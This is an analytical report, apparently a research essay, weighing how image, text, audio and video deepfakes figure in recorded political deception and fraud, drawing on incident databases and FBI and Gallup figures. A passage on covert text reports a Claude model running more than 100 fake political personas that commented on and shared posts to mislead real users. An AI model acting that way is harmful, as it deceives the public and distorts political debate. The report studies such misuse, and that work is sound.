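The archive's incident titles often name the modality, so they allow a rough count, but the count depends heavily on where the editors have looked. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 and grouped 25 of them under political influence. Thirteen of those 25 titles mention AI-made video and five mention AI-made still images. However, 11 of the 13 video cases come from Kosovo, where Atherton had searched local news, working backwards in time. Outside Kosovo, two titles mention video and two mention images. Atherton warns readers not to treat such groupings as measures of frequency.

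The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that compiles incident entries from news articles, but its categories are too coarse to count incidents by modality. *Trump Administration Uses AI-Generated Deepfakes for Political Disinformation* (2025) covers both images and videos, but the field for the AI system's task contains only "Content generation". Some entries don't describe a specific event. *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026), for example, is based on a general warning from experts about text, audio and video scams.

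The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, compiled at Purdue University, records the modality of each item. In *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) explained that they started from news reports about prominent deepfakes and followed links to related articles and posts. They initially left out audio-only recordings, partly because people tend to believe what they see, so visual fakes could arguably do the most damage to trust. That choice partly assumed that video matters more than audio, so the early database cannot be used to test whether it does.

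*In Focus* (Schonauer, 2026) repeated a Guardian report that the Purdue team had catalogued more than 1,000 posts with fake images or videos since the start of 2025. But many political deepfakes are not meant to fool anyone. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) examined 70 from the 2024 US presidential election and classed only 11.6% as both realistic and hostile to the person shown.

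For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues gathered a separate collection of 231 deepfakes from that election, taken from social media between May and December 2024. It included 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. The researchers counted a video with fake sound as both video and audio, so there were probably fewer than 24 audio-only deepfakes.

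Fact-check datasets start from false claims, and researchers then assess what role AI played in them. In *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), 83 trained raters classified the claims in 135,838 English-language fact checks, the latest from late 2023. About 80% of recent claims depended on a picture, recording or video. Video was the most common of these from 2022 and appeared in more than 60% of the claims that used media. But AI material of any kind was rare in the fact checks until spring 2023, so most of those videos must have been cheapfakes. People who said that video would dominate online deception were right, but they wrongly assumed that it would need AI.

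The raters studied methods of manipulation in detail only for images. Among images with altered or invented content, AI-generated ones rose during 2023 from a tiny share to nearly the level of conventional photo edits. False captions and other misleading context remained more common than either. Images overall did not become more common in false claims during this rise, which suggests that some people used AI images in place of other kinds. Cheapfakes still outnumbered deepfakes in a small count from the Philippines. Fact-checkers there identified 35 altered claims during the 2025 midterm campaign, and Gonzales and Chua (2025) reported that 11 probably involved deepfakes.

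Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* includes a figure for every modality. In September 2026, it listed about 2,400 publicly reported incidents, nearly all from the previous two years. Resemble AI sells deepfake detection, so it benefits from a large total, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate video relative to audio.

| Collection | Period | What it counts | Image | Text | Audio | Video |
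|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | January 2023 to March 2024 | Links between tactics and modalities | 33% | 30% | 20% | 17% |
| Postiglione and colleagues | May to December 2024 | Deepfakes about one election | 73% | Excluded | 10% | 16% |
| Resemble AI | Mostly the two years to September 2026 | Publicly reported incidents | 36% | 5% | 19% | 39% |

### Did video's share rise after 2025?

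None of these datasets can show whether video's share of recorded cases rose after cheap video generators appeared in 2025. The datasets that separate modalities by a consistent method stop in 2023 or 2024, and those that continue into 2026 either combine the modalities or, like Resemble AI's, give one breakdown for the whole period.

The first and last rows of the table are hard to compare because the two teams searched different sources and counted different units. With text excluded, because Resemble AI hardly covers it, video has 24% of the remaining links in the Marchal collection and about 41% of the remaining incidents in Resemble AI's. One would expect a rise if cheap generators had made a difference, but a single product can also shift the later figure. According to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*, Resemble AI linked most of the attacks it recorded in the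 first half of 2026 to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, so the later share may be weak evidence about attackers in general.

MIT's timeline is similarly limited because its published summary does not separate video, voice and image generators. Together, the three account for about half of all incidents in the timeline, after a dramatic increase since 2022. Counts for past years also keep changing as older cases are added. Atherton's May 2026 roundup, for example, includes a 2023 fake of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. A chart drawn next year could therefore show a different trend for the same period than one drawn today.

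The clearest evidence of an increase in AI-generated video comes from child sexual abuse material. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. Its analysts assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Videos made up about 43% of the 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in Raza's total. These figures count files, and one offender can produce hundreds, so they don't measure how many more people were making videos.

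A fairly small project could answer the question for misuse as a whole. Researchers would take a random sample of incidents from each year since 2023, grouped by when they happened, and record every modality in each one. They would need to use the same news outlets throughout, so that extra incidents found by a new search in one country would not be mistaken for a worldwide trend.

### How the biases would change the ranking

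Video probably looks more common than it is because the press prefers striking stories. Raza argues that a single fake video of a head of state leads to international coverage and policy hearings, while cloned-voice fraud and fake nudes of classmates mostly appear as totals in periodic reports. Correcting for this would put video further behind in the Marchal collection and might move it out of first place in Resemble AI's.

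Novelty can inflate the counts for other modalities too. Dufour and colleagues calculated a "Hype Index", the average number of fact checks about each image. The index for AI-generated images rose sharply in early 2023, when a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, then fell back to about the level for ordinary edited photographs. The Marchal collection begins in the same months, so it may overrepresent images for the same reason.

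Unnoticed machine-written text biases the counts in the opposite direction, making text look rarer than it is. Text is only eight links behind images in the Marchal collection, so if the researchers missed one text link in ten and no image links, text should have come first. The same bias could explain much of why text makes up only 5% of Resemble AI's figures, although a database built around deepfakes would probably contain little text anyway.

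Uncertainty about whether anyone used AI affects audio most, and it could make the audio count too high or too low. A phone call usually leaves no recording, so a victim may never learn that the voice was synthetic. FBI complaints have the same problem because they depend on what victims notice. But a frightened parent may also mistake a human impostor for a clone, since criminals posed as relatives by phone long before AI could help them. Many titles in the AI Incident Database include words such as "purported" because of this uncertainty. If nine of the 51 audio links in the Marchal collection involved no AI, video would move into third place. If a similar number of real voice clones went unrecognised, counting them would double audio's lead over video.

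The number of Americans who lose money each year to investment scams that use deepfakes is very uncertain. For 2025, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI, and an estimate of 1.24 million victims of deepfake "pig-butchering" scams, in which a fraudster builds up a relationship before proposing an investment. The second figure is about 280 times the first, and neither separates video from images or voices.

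Companies have their own reasons not to report deepfake fraud. Resemble AI found only 15 publicly reported corporate cases in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Guide. Criminals who target companies mostly rely on messages, calls and video meetings, so including the unreported cases would probably raise the shares of text, audio and video relative to still images.

Differences in the size of cases may matter more than any of these biases. Atherton's August list counts a call to a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area from someone using a clone of her daughter's voice as one incident, and an investment scam network with 15,500 web domains as another. The OECD's *AI-Driven Deepfake Scams Cause Widespread Financial Harm in the U.S.* (2025) is a single entry for more than 105,000 attacks. Counting messages instead of cases would almost certainly put text first, because one phishing campaign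 or bot network can send millions. Video would probably also rise, since a scam advertisement with a fake celebrity can run thousands of times. Audio, apart from robocalls, would probably fall to last place, because a call in a relative's voice usually reaches one person.

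## Which modalities mattered in elections and political deception?

The two deepfakes most often cited as election attacks, a Slovak recording from 2023 and an American robocall from 2024, were audio. There is no good evidence that either changed a result. Propagandists have since routinely used machine-written text, and campaigns in the 2026 US midterms openly paid to broadcast AI video.

### The Slovak recording

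Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a two-minute recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, who led a pro-European party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist. Both quickly said it was fake. Slovak law restricted election coverage in the last two days of the campaign, so journalists had little chance to rebut it. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (de Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) reports that the recording appears to have spread widely on Telegram channels that supported Šimečka's main rival, Robert Fico. Fico, who won the election, said nothing about the recording, but other prominent politicians shared it.

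Newspapers asked whether this was the first election swung by a deepfake, and the guide to audio fakes that Nieman Lab republished in 2024 said the recording had helped to swing it. The recording cannot explain why Šimečka led in the exit polls but lost the official count, though much of the speculation rested on that difference. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so anyone the recording had turned against Šimečka would already have voted for someone else and could have told the pollsters so. De Nadal and Jančárik's explanation, that many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and would not talk to them, is more likely. A sudden fall in Šimečka's support between the last polls before the recording and the vote would be better evidence that the recording mattered, although a late swing can have many causes.

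They also argue that Fico's message would have found a large audience anyway. Websites and social media accounts had promoted pro-Kremlin stories in Slovakia since at least 2010. Nearly four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as their traditional Slavic brother, and 69% thought refugees got preferential treatment. Only 18% trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation.

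These figures show that Fico could have won without the recording, but not that it had no effect. The widespread belief in rigged elections is especially hard to interpret because it made the recording more credible, as de Nadal and Jančárik point out, but also meant that many listeners already suspected what they heard and had less reason to change their vote.

De Nadal and Jančárik also doubt the opposite view, that deepfakes hardly matter because few people consume misinformation. Much of the evidence for it comes from countries where people trust the news more than Slovaks do, and researchers cannot easily see what circulates in private messaging apps. Tódová at first thought the recording too implausible for anyone to believe. Then friends told her that their college-educated colleagues believed it and were sharing it. Some people were clearly deceived, but nobody knows how many, or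 whether any of them voted differently as a result.

The fake was audio, but some commentators treated it as a warning about video. De Nadal and Jančárik quote a Financial Times article on the case, which included the question of "how long video evidence will continue to be regarded as trustworthy".

### The Biden robocall

The robocall is much better documented, because the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, obtained the emails and payment records behind it. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script in which President Biden told Democrats to skip the New Hampshire primary and save their votes for November. Kramer included "malarkey", a word Biden was known for. At 8:57 on a Saturday morning in January 2024, he emailed the script to a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. By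 10:13 the magician had sent back two versions in Biden's voice, made with software from ElevenLabs.

The calls went out the next evening, two days before the primary. They appeared to come from the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Faking the number required no AI, and Kramer told investigators that he chose a local one because people would be more likely to answer.

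Kramer's father paid the magician $150 on Kramer's behalf. The magician later told NBC News that the recording had cost $1 and taken less than 20 minutes to make, according to Nieman Lab. Kramer said he paid $500 to have the calls sent, Reuters reported. Sending the calls therefore cost more than three times the magician's fee, and the AI software was a trivial part of the total.

The calling company had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening. Kramer had originally asked for about 25,000, and he later told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 likely Democratic voters. How many people heard it is unknown, since some calls must have gone unanswered or reached an answering machine that nobody checked in time.

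Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the calls' effect on turnout. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate by tens of thousands of votes, so the calls could not have changed the winner even if each had kept one of his supporters at home. They could still have discouraged a few hundred people from voting. A researcher could look for such an effect by using the list of numbers dialled and the public record of who voted to compare turnout among people on the list with turnout among similar Democrats who got no call. With 5,000 people in each group and turnout near 50%, the comparison would probably detect a drop of three percentage points but could easily miss a drop of one.

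The legal consequences are clearer. Less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on calls with artificial voices covered AI-generated voices. In September 2024 it fined Kramer $6 million, about 9,000 times what he had spent. CyberScoop reported that the FCC charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls, then doubled the total because the conduct was serious. However, the law he broke prohibits misleading caller identification, whatever the caller says, so an actor reading the same script from the same false number would also have broken it. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million after the FCC had sought $2 million, according to WBUR (2024).

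In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 criminal counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had admitted organising the calls but said he meant them as a warning about AI.

### Would the deceivers have managed without AI?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think Kramer could have hired an impersonator. They had argued in 2023 that AI gave propagandists no new abilities, and they tested that argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They took every case from WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024 and judged whether the person responsible had meant to deceive. For each deceptive case, they estimated the cost of making something similar with a photo editor,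 a video editor or a voice actor.

They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. The most common use in this group was campaigning, as when a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. The group also included chatbots' wrong answers about elections, which were accidents and so are little evidence of how people misuse AI. The other 39 cases included four financial scams that used politicians' faces. Excluding the scams leaves 74 cases, of which 35 were deceptive.

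None of the deceptive items would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The makers of one video in the database hired an actor instead of using AI. The database's best-known images suggested that Taylor Swift and her fans supported Donald Trump, and anyone with Photoshop could have added a slogan to a picture of Swift.

This is some of the best evidence that AI added little to political deception in 2024, but an alternative can be cheap and still less convenient than AI. Kramer had his recording within 76 minutes. An impersonator might have asked what it was for, and might have refused or later talked to the police, although the magician who made the AI recording also talked to reporters. AI has a larger advantage in writing a thousand different posts in five languages, and the cost of doing that can't be inferred from the price of a single item.

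A database built from journalists' work also probably misses most covert text, and even openly labelled material can be hard to find. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* describes how researchers searched the advertising archives of Meta and Google by eye for a small grey line marking an advertisement as digitally created, because the companies had left the label out of the downloadable data. The team's archive ended up with 71 examples of AI use, and small totals like this partly reflect how difficult the search was.

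Kapoor and Narayanan also point to how often people used cheapfakes. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found seven times as many cheapfakes as AI fakes in its collection of falsehoods about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. One Indian cheapfake removed the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, making him seem to predict victory for the prime minister.

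The gap was narrower in the Philippines in 2025, where the fact checks that Gonzales and Chua analysed included about two cheapfakes for every likely deepfake. One set of cheapfakes altered a television host's real endorsement of one Senate candidate so that it appeared to support 12 of his competitors. Fact-checkers in these countries worked differently, so the falling ratio is only weak evidence that deepfakes were becoming more common relative to cheapfakes.

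Ten of the 11 Philippine deepfakes had altered audio and nine had altered video, so at least eight had both. It makes little sense to ask whether audio or video was the greater threat in such cases. Some of the 11 used famous faces to sell products or promote scams and were not about the election.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that political falsehoods succeed when they tell people what they already believe, so better technology makes little difference. Slovakia fits this explanation well, because so many people there already believed in election rigging. However, the explanation is better at showing why a fake might fail to change minds than why propagandists made so few, since they had good reason to try a method that cost them almost nothing.

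### What propagandists did with AI in India and Taiwan

Daepp and colleagues conducted 55 interviews with people in the field in Taiwan and India. They then sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the maker hid the use of AI and whether the portrayal was flattering.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a prime minister surrounded by religious imagery | "Auth fakes", such as holiday greetings that a candidate authorised in a clone of his own voice |
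| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders' faces on actors bemoaning their failures in a Bollywood scene | "Deep fakes", such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

Most warnings before 2024 concerned the bottom right of the table, but political consultants mainly wanted to persuade people, and they could do that without deceiving them. One of them, Ritwick Shrivastav, said his team deliberately made a picture of a candidate look like a cartoon. Viewers who liked the message did not care whether the picture was real.

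In Taiwan, the main concern was the volume of propaganda. Interviewees described efforts to crowd out some political stories and amplify others, often with material that was not strictly false. After a government alert about a satellite was mistranslated into English as a missile warning, many slightly different AI-written posts about it appeared. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared such campaigns to an attack that brings down a website by flooding it with traffic.

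An Indian influencer said that people still did the posting, since labour was cheap, but ChatGPT gave them more varied captions than a human writer would. Identical captions would have shown observers that someone had paid for the campaign. Translation mattered too. Investigators in Taiwan used to recognise mainland Chinese propaganda by mistakes in the conversion from simplified to traditional characters, which AI can now avoid. Ethan Tu, who founded a popular Taiwanese forum, became suspicious of accounts that argued in fluent Chinese on his site and in English on American ones.

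Taiwanese groups also saw text-focused websites expand into AI-made video, including clips with artificial newsreaders. Such clips are harder to trace than text or photographs because most video platforms offer no way to search for earlier copies.

Indian fact-checkers noticed fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs' software after the company began charging about $1 a month. Hardly anyone in politics would have found that expensive, but paying linked each user to an identifiable account. If the fact-checkers were right, the risk of being traced deterred people more than the price did. This is some of the best evidence that legal and reputational fears held creators back, but the fact-checkers had no count of all the clones in circulation, and some users may have moved to a free service.

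Consultants and influencers have good reason to tell researchers that they avoid deception, which weakens the interview evidence. Daepp and colleagues interviewed creators only in India, so their account of propaganda in Taiwan comes from the people trying to stop it. But the creators' explanation also fits what has happened outside politics, where scammers and makers of sexual deepfakes have less to fear and have used the technology freely.

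Covert political deepfakes mostly appeared during brief periods when people were uncertain and rebuttals came slowly, such as a border clash or the days before an election. The Slovak recording and the Biden robocall both appeared two days before a vote. This pattern was foreseeable, since Craig Silverman, a journalist who investigates online manipulation, had said in 2022 that deepfakes would be most dangerous in the last 48 hours of a campaign.

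### Covert text and private messages

AI companies can see some propaganda that the public cannot, because they have records of how people use their models. In spring 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a commercial service that had used Claude to manage more than 100 fake political personas for clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments for the accounts and decided when each should like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but nothing they posted went viral.

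OpenAI reported in June 2025 that it had banned the accounts behind several such operations. One, probably based in China, wrote both posts and the replies to them, so that the posts seemed to attract genuine discussion. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigations, said that using AI had generally not brought these operations more engagement.

These disclosures confirm that propagandists use text models for the kind of work that Daepp and colleagues heard about in India and Taiwan. They are poor evidence that text matters more than other modalities, because a company whose main product is a chatbot will mostly discover misuse of that chatbot. The companies also cannot see operators who run freely downloadable models on their own computers. Low engagement is weak evidence that a campaign failed, because a network meant to make an opinion look popular, or to bury an opposing one, may succeed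 without a single popular post.

Other political impersonators approached a few powerful people privately. In May 2025 the FBI warned that someone had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The sender gained their trust, then sent a link, supposedly to continue the conversation on another messaging service. The link could give the sender access to their accounts. An attacker could then use an official's account to approach that person's contacts more convincingly.

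In the summer of 2025 someone used this method to impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had warned about realistic fake video as a senator in 2019. According to a State Department cable obtained by journalists, the impersonator contacted at least five people on the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemail for at least two of them. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts were not very sophisticated and had failed.

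A voice message suits this kind of deception because it sounds personal but doesn't let the recipient question the speaker. A live video call would give the target more chances to notice a mistake. These attacks had little to do with voters, and the harm would have come from stolen accounts or information. Someone who counts only public deepfakes would miss them, even though one success against a foreign minister could matter more than many misleading posts.

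### The 2026 US midterms

AI-generated video became common in American campaigns in 2026. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

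The growth was rapid even within the year. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI advertisements by May, backed by about $20 million. By early September it had found 164, backed by just under $80 million. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the group's October count was 220 videos and more than $137 million.

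Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes the method behind the earlier figures. Researchers followed news reports, searched for advertisements with AI disclaimers and looked for signs of AI in the material they were already monitoring. They then added up a commercial tracking firm's estimates of what sponsors had spent on each advertisement. They regard the total as an undercount, since no federal rule requires a disclaimer and some uses of AI are invisible. In the September count, 69% of the advertisements had no disclaimer.

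The dollar totals include the whole cost of promoting an advertisement, however little AI it contains. A sponsor that spends $1 million to broadcast an advertisement with one AI-generated shot of a handshake adds as much to the total as one that spends $1 million to broadcast a fabricated speech by an opponent. The totals therefore measure how much exposure campaigns bought for advertisements with some AI in them, and are a poor measure of how much deception voters saw.

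The comparison with 2024 is also sensitive to small omissions, because the Wesleyan group found less than $50,000 of spending on AI advertisements in that cycle. If it missed a single advertisement with $500,000 of spending, the true increase would be about 340-fold. But researchers are very unlikely to have overlooked anything close to $187 million of AI advertising in 2024, so the increase is real and very large.

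Some of the advertisements fabricated speech. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. Talarico accused those behind such advertisements of lying about a candidate. Earlier in the year, a Republican group called Citizens for Sanity paid at least $100,000 for an advertising campaign in which a fake Talarico sang a parody song in a dress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). The newspaper found that sponsors used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents.

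This fits poorly with the idea that fear of exposure deters political deepfakes. Paxton was a candidate for high office with a reputation to protect, and his campaign published the video on its own account. Indian creators, by contrast, had mostly chosen praise or open parody. Part of the explanation may be that many of the American videos were also close to parody. Few viewers would think that Talarico had let someone film him with the crayon. But viewers can recognise that a scene is artificial and still take the words as a fair summary of the candidate's views. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan group, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise these advertisements as AI may still be influenced by the misinformation in them.

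American sponsors may also have expected milder consequences if they were caught. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so its law did not cover advertisements that ran in the spring and summer. Ridout thinks part of the reason Republican campaigns used AI more is that their voters were more likely to accept it, given their leaders' support for the technology. If so, reputational fears can vary between parties in the same country, and they may fade as voters get used to AI video.

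Evidence of an effect on voters is much weaker than evidence of use. The AI advertisements from Citizens for Sanity had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June, according to PolitiFact, but an impression means only that an advertisement appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. High spending and rapid adoption do not prove that the advertisements worked either, because campaigns may have liked a cheap way to illustrate an attack they would have made anyway.

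The advertisements may even harm the sponsor. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence of this and notes that Andrew Cuomo drew widespread criticism for AI advertisements about Zohran Mamdani during the 2025 race for mayor of New York. Mamdani won, but a single election result cannot show that the advertisements hurt Cuomo. Fico's victory likewise does not show that the Slovak recording helped him.

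Campaigns could learn more about the effect of video by showing some voters an accusation in an AI video of an opponent and others the same accusation in text or with ordinary photographs, then comparing how each group intends to vote. Without that comparison, they could easily mistake an effect of the accusation for an effect of the video.

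## Which modalities drive losses from fraud?

Investment fraud accounted for 71% of the AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. These schemes can combine machine-written messages with fake video and audio of celebrities, so the losses can't be attributed to a single modality. Calls in a relative's cloned voice attract a lot of publicity but accounted for less than 1% of the reported AI-related losses.

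### The FBI's first count of AI-related crime

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, was the first edition to give losses from AI-related crime, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Those complaints made up 2.2% of the roughly one million it received that year, and their losses made up 4.3% of the $20.9 billion reported. The average loss per complaint was about $39,900, almost twice the average for all complaints.

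The FBI sorts complaints by type of crime and does not record the modality. The table shows the four crimes with the largest AI-related losses and some others that help compare modalities.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all AI-related losses | Average loss | AI-related share of all losses from this crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 70.7% | $145,100 | 7.3% |
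| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 3.4% | $224,100 | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | 2.2% | $33,900 | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.1% | $30,400 | 2.0% |
| Family "distress" scams (part of romance and confidence fraud) | Not given | Just over $5 million | About 0.6% | Not given | Not given |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 1.4% | $18,200 | 3.5% |
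| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.8% | $27,200 | 0.9% |

The bureau labels a complaint AI-related if it refers to AI. A victim who never suspected a chatbot would not mention one, so the label misses some cases. It probably also includes cases where the fraudsters used no AI. A complaint about a sham fund that promised profits from AI trading would fit the definition, even if people wrote every message and made every call. That error would mostly inflate the figure for investment fraud.

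The breakdown by crime is also incomplete, covering only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints and $799 million of the losses. The other $95 million could change the order of the smaller categories, but investment fraud would still be far ahead even if all of it came from one other crime.

### What the FBI figures miss

Most victims never complain to the FBI, so surveys are a useful check. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults early in 2026, drawn from a panel that Gallup recruits mainly by calling random telephone numbers. Of the adults surveyed, 472 said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025, and they described the one that cost the most.

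Respondents thought that AI or a deepfake was involved in 12% of these scams. Sampling error alone could easily move that figure by three percentage points either way. Gallup cautions that victims may find AI hard to detect, and some may also blame AI for what a person did.

Gallup's share is more than five times the 2.2% in the FBI's data, but much of the gap may come from differences in method. Gallup asked about AI directly, while the FBI relies on people to mention it in their complaints. The FBI's data also include many complaints about threats, data breaches and other crimes that Gallup left out.

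Gallup estimates that American adults lost $68 billion to scams in 2025. It multiplied the adult population by the 5.8% who said they had personally lost money, and by their average loss of $4,371. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few very large losses strongly affect the average. If scams with AI caused the same average loss as other scams, 12% of the total, or about $8 billion, would be AI-related, which is nine times the FBI's figure. Gallup gives no separate losses for scams with AI, however, and its question combined all the modalities.

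Victims reported 13% of the scams to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. The rate was 20% for scams costing $2,000 or more and 3% for those costing less than $125. The FBI therefore sees a larger share of big frauds than of small ones, and its figures understate losses from any modality that criminals use mostly for small thefts.

International figures are no more precise about modality. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) draws on reports from member countries, its own databases, and information from companies and academics. It describes AI chatbots, voice clones and fake video in use around the world but does not divide losses among them. Its estimate that fraud cost the world $442 billion in 2025 comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and covers fraud with and without AI.

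### Why investment fraud has no single modality

The schemes that cost victims the most money take time. According to the FBI, criminals who sell fake cryptocurrency investments typically make contact by text message, on social media, through advertisements or on dating apps. They move the conversation to a messaging service and direct the victim to a trading website or app that shows invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

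Fraudsters can use AI at several points in a scam. The FBI says they use it to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Sham investment clubs also use AI-generated video and voices of celebrities, executives and other trusted figures. A retired teacher might join a club because she saw a video of a famous investor, then send it her savings after two months of friendly messages. Her loss can't be attributed to video or text alone, because the video led her to join and the messages persuaded her to pay.

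Any ranking of modalities by AI fraud losses depends mostly on what share of the investment losses one assumes each modality caused. Losses from all the other crimes in the FBI's breakdown total $167 million. Even if cloned voices caused all of those losses, a modality that caused a third of the investment losses would rank higher, at $211 million. Text and video could each plausibly account for that much, and the use of celebrity voices means that audio accounts for some of the investment losses too.

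The FBI points out that investment fraud of all kinds cost victims $8.6 billion, and takes this as evidence that many of them do not realise how much AI may be involved. Some surely don't, but the gap between that total and the $632 million linked to AI would be the same if most of the fraudsters had used no AI. The bureau itself says that the gangs behind cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion, use trafficked people as forced labour. Those workers may have chatbots to help them, but the gap doesn't show how many do.

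The complaints probably contain better evidence. The FBI could read a few hundred of the 4,356 and record what the victim saw, heard or read at each stage. The sample should include all the largest losses, since a few cases may account for much of the money. This would at least show how often a fake video appeared, and whether victims who saw one lost more than those who only exchanged messages.

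### Cloned voices in family emergencies

In the usual family emergency scam, someone phones an older person and pretends to be a grandchild who has had an accident or needs bail. A voice clone lets the caller sound like the real grandchild. The FBI calls these "distress" scams and puts the losses at just over $5 million, while AI-related investment fraud cost more than 100 times as much.

These calls also account for little of the AI-related losses that older people report. Victims aged 60 or over reported $352 million in such losses, and distress scams would make up only about 1.5% of that even if every victim of these scams were in that age group.

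The true losses are certainly higher. Some victims are too ashamed to complain, and others never learn that the voice was synthetic, since listeners often can't tell. The FBI also assigns each complaint only one crime type, so a fake kidnapping might count as extortion. But if victims reported distress scams to federal law enforcement at the 7% rate that Gallup estimates for scams in general, the real losses would be around $70 million, or about 0.1% of Gallup's estimate for all scams. The ranking would change only if victims underreported voice clones far more than they underreport investment fraud.

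Voice cloning accounts for only part of the losses, because human impostors could already run this scam. The FBI does not report how much human impostors take, so its figures can't show how much cloning adds. Its wording also leaves some doubt about whether the $5 million includes scams in which nobody cloned a voice.

The total is probably small partly because most impostors don't need to sound like a particular person. When Gallup asked whom the scammers had pretended to be, the most common answers were a technical support worker (19%), a bank or credit union employee (15%), someone in government, politics or law enforcement (14%), and a financial adviser (13%). Few people know what their bank's fraud department sounds like, so a confident stranger can impersonate it. A voice clone helps only when the target knows the voice, which limits its use to impersonating relatives, friends, colleagues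 and famous people. The criminal also has to find a recording of that person and know how they are connected to the target.

Family emergency scams do not always depend on sound, either. INTERPOL reports a rise in fake kidnappings in which criminals use AI-generated images and videos of the target's loved ones to demand a ransom, but it gives no figures for losses. If pictures work better than a voice on the phone, family emergency scams may become another case where several modalities contribute to the losses.

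Financial losses are an especially poor measure of the harm from cloned-voice kidnapping scams. A mother who believes for ten minutes that someone has kidnapped her daughter may suffer badly, but if she never pays, she adds nothing to the FBI's loss figures. Gallup found that 73% of people in scammed households felt some harm to their mental health, but that figure covers scams of every kind. Nobody has compared the distress caused by a cloned-voice call with that caused by the theft of a pension.

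### The $25 million video call

The $25.6 million Arup theft is still the best evidence that fake video can cause a large loss. A fake video call persuaded an employee who had doubted the fraudsters' written request, because seeing and talking to someone is a sensible way to check a strange message.

By comparison, losses in all 135 complaints to the FBI about AI-related business email compromise in 2025 totaled $30.3 million. One more theft the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled that total. Annual figures are a poor guide to the risk companies face from fake video, because a single call may account for most of the difference between one year's losses and the next.

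The AI-related cases had an average loss of $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise as a whole. AI may have helped the criminals ask for more. They may also have saved their best fakes for the richest targets, or companies may have investigated large losses more carefully and so found signs of AI that they would otherwise have missed. One large loss could also have raised the average substantially, since a single loss of $10 million would be a third of the total for all 135 companies.

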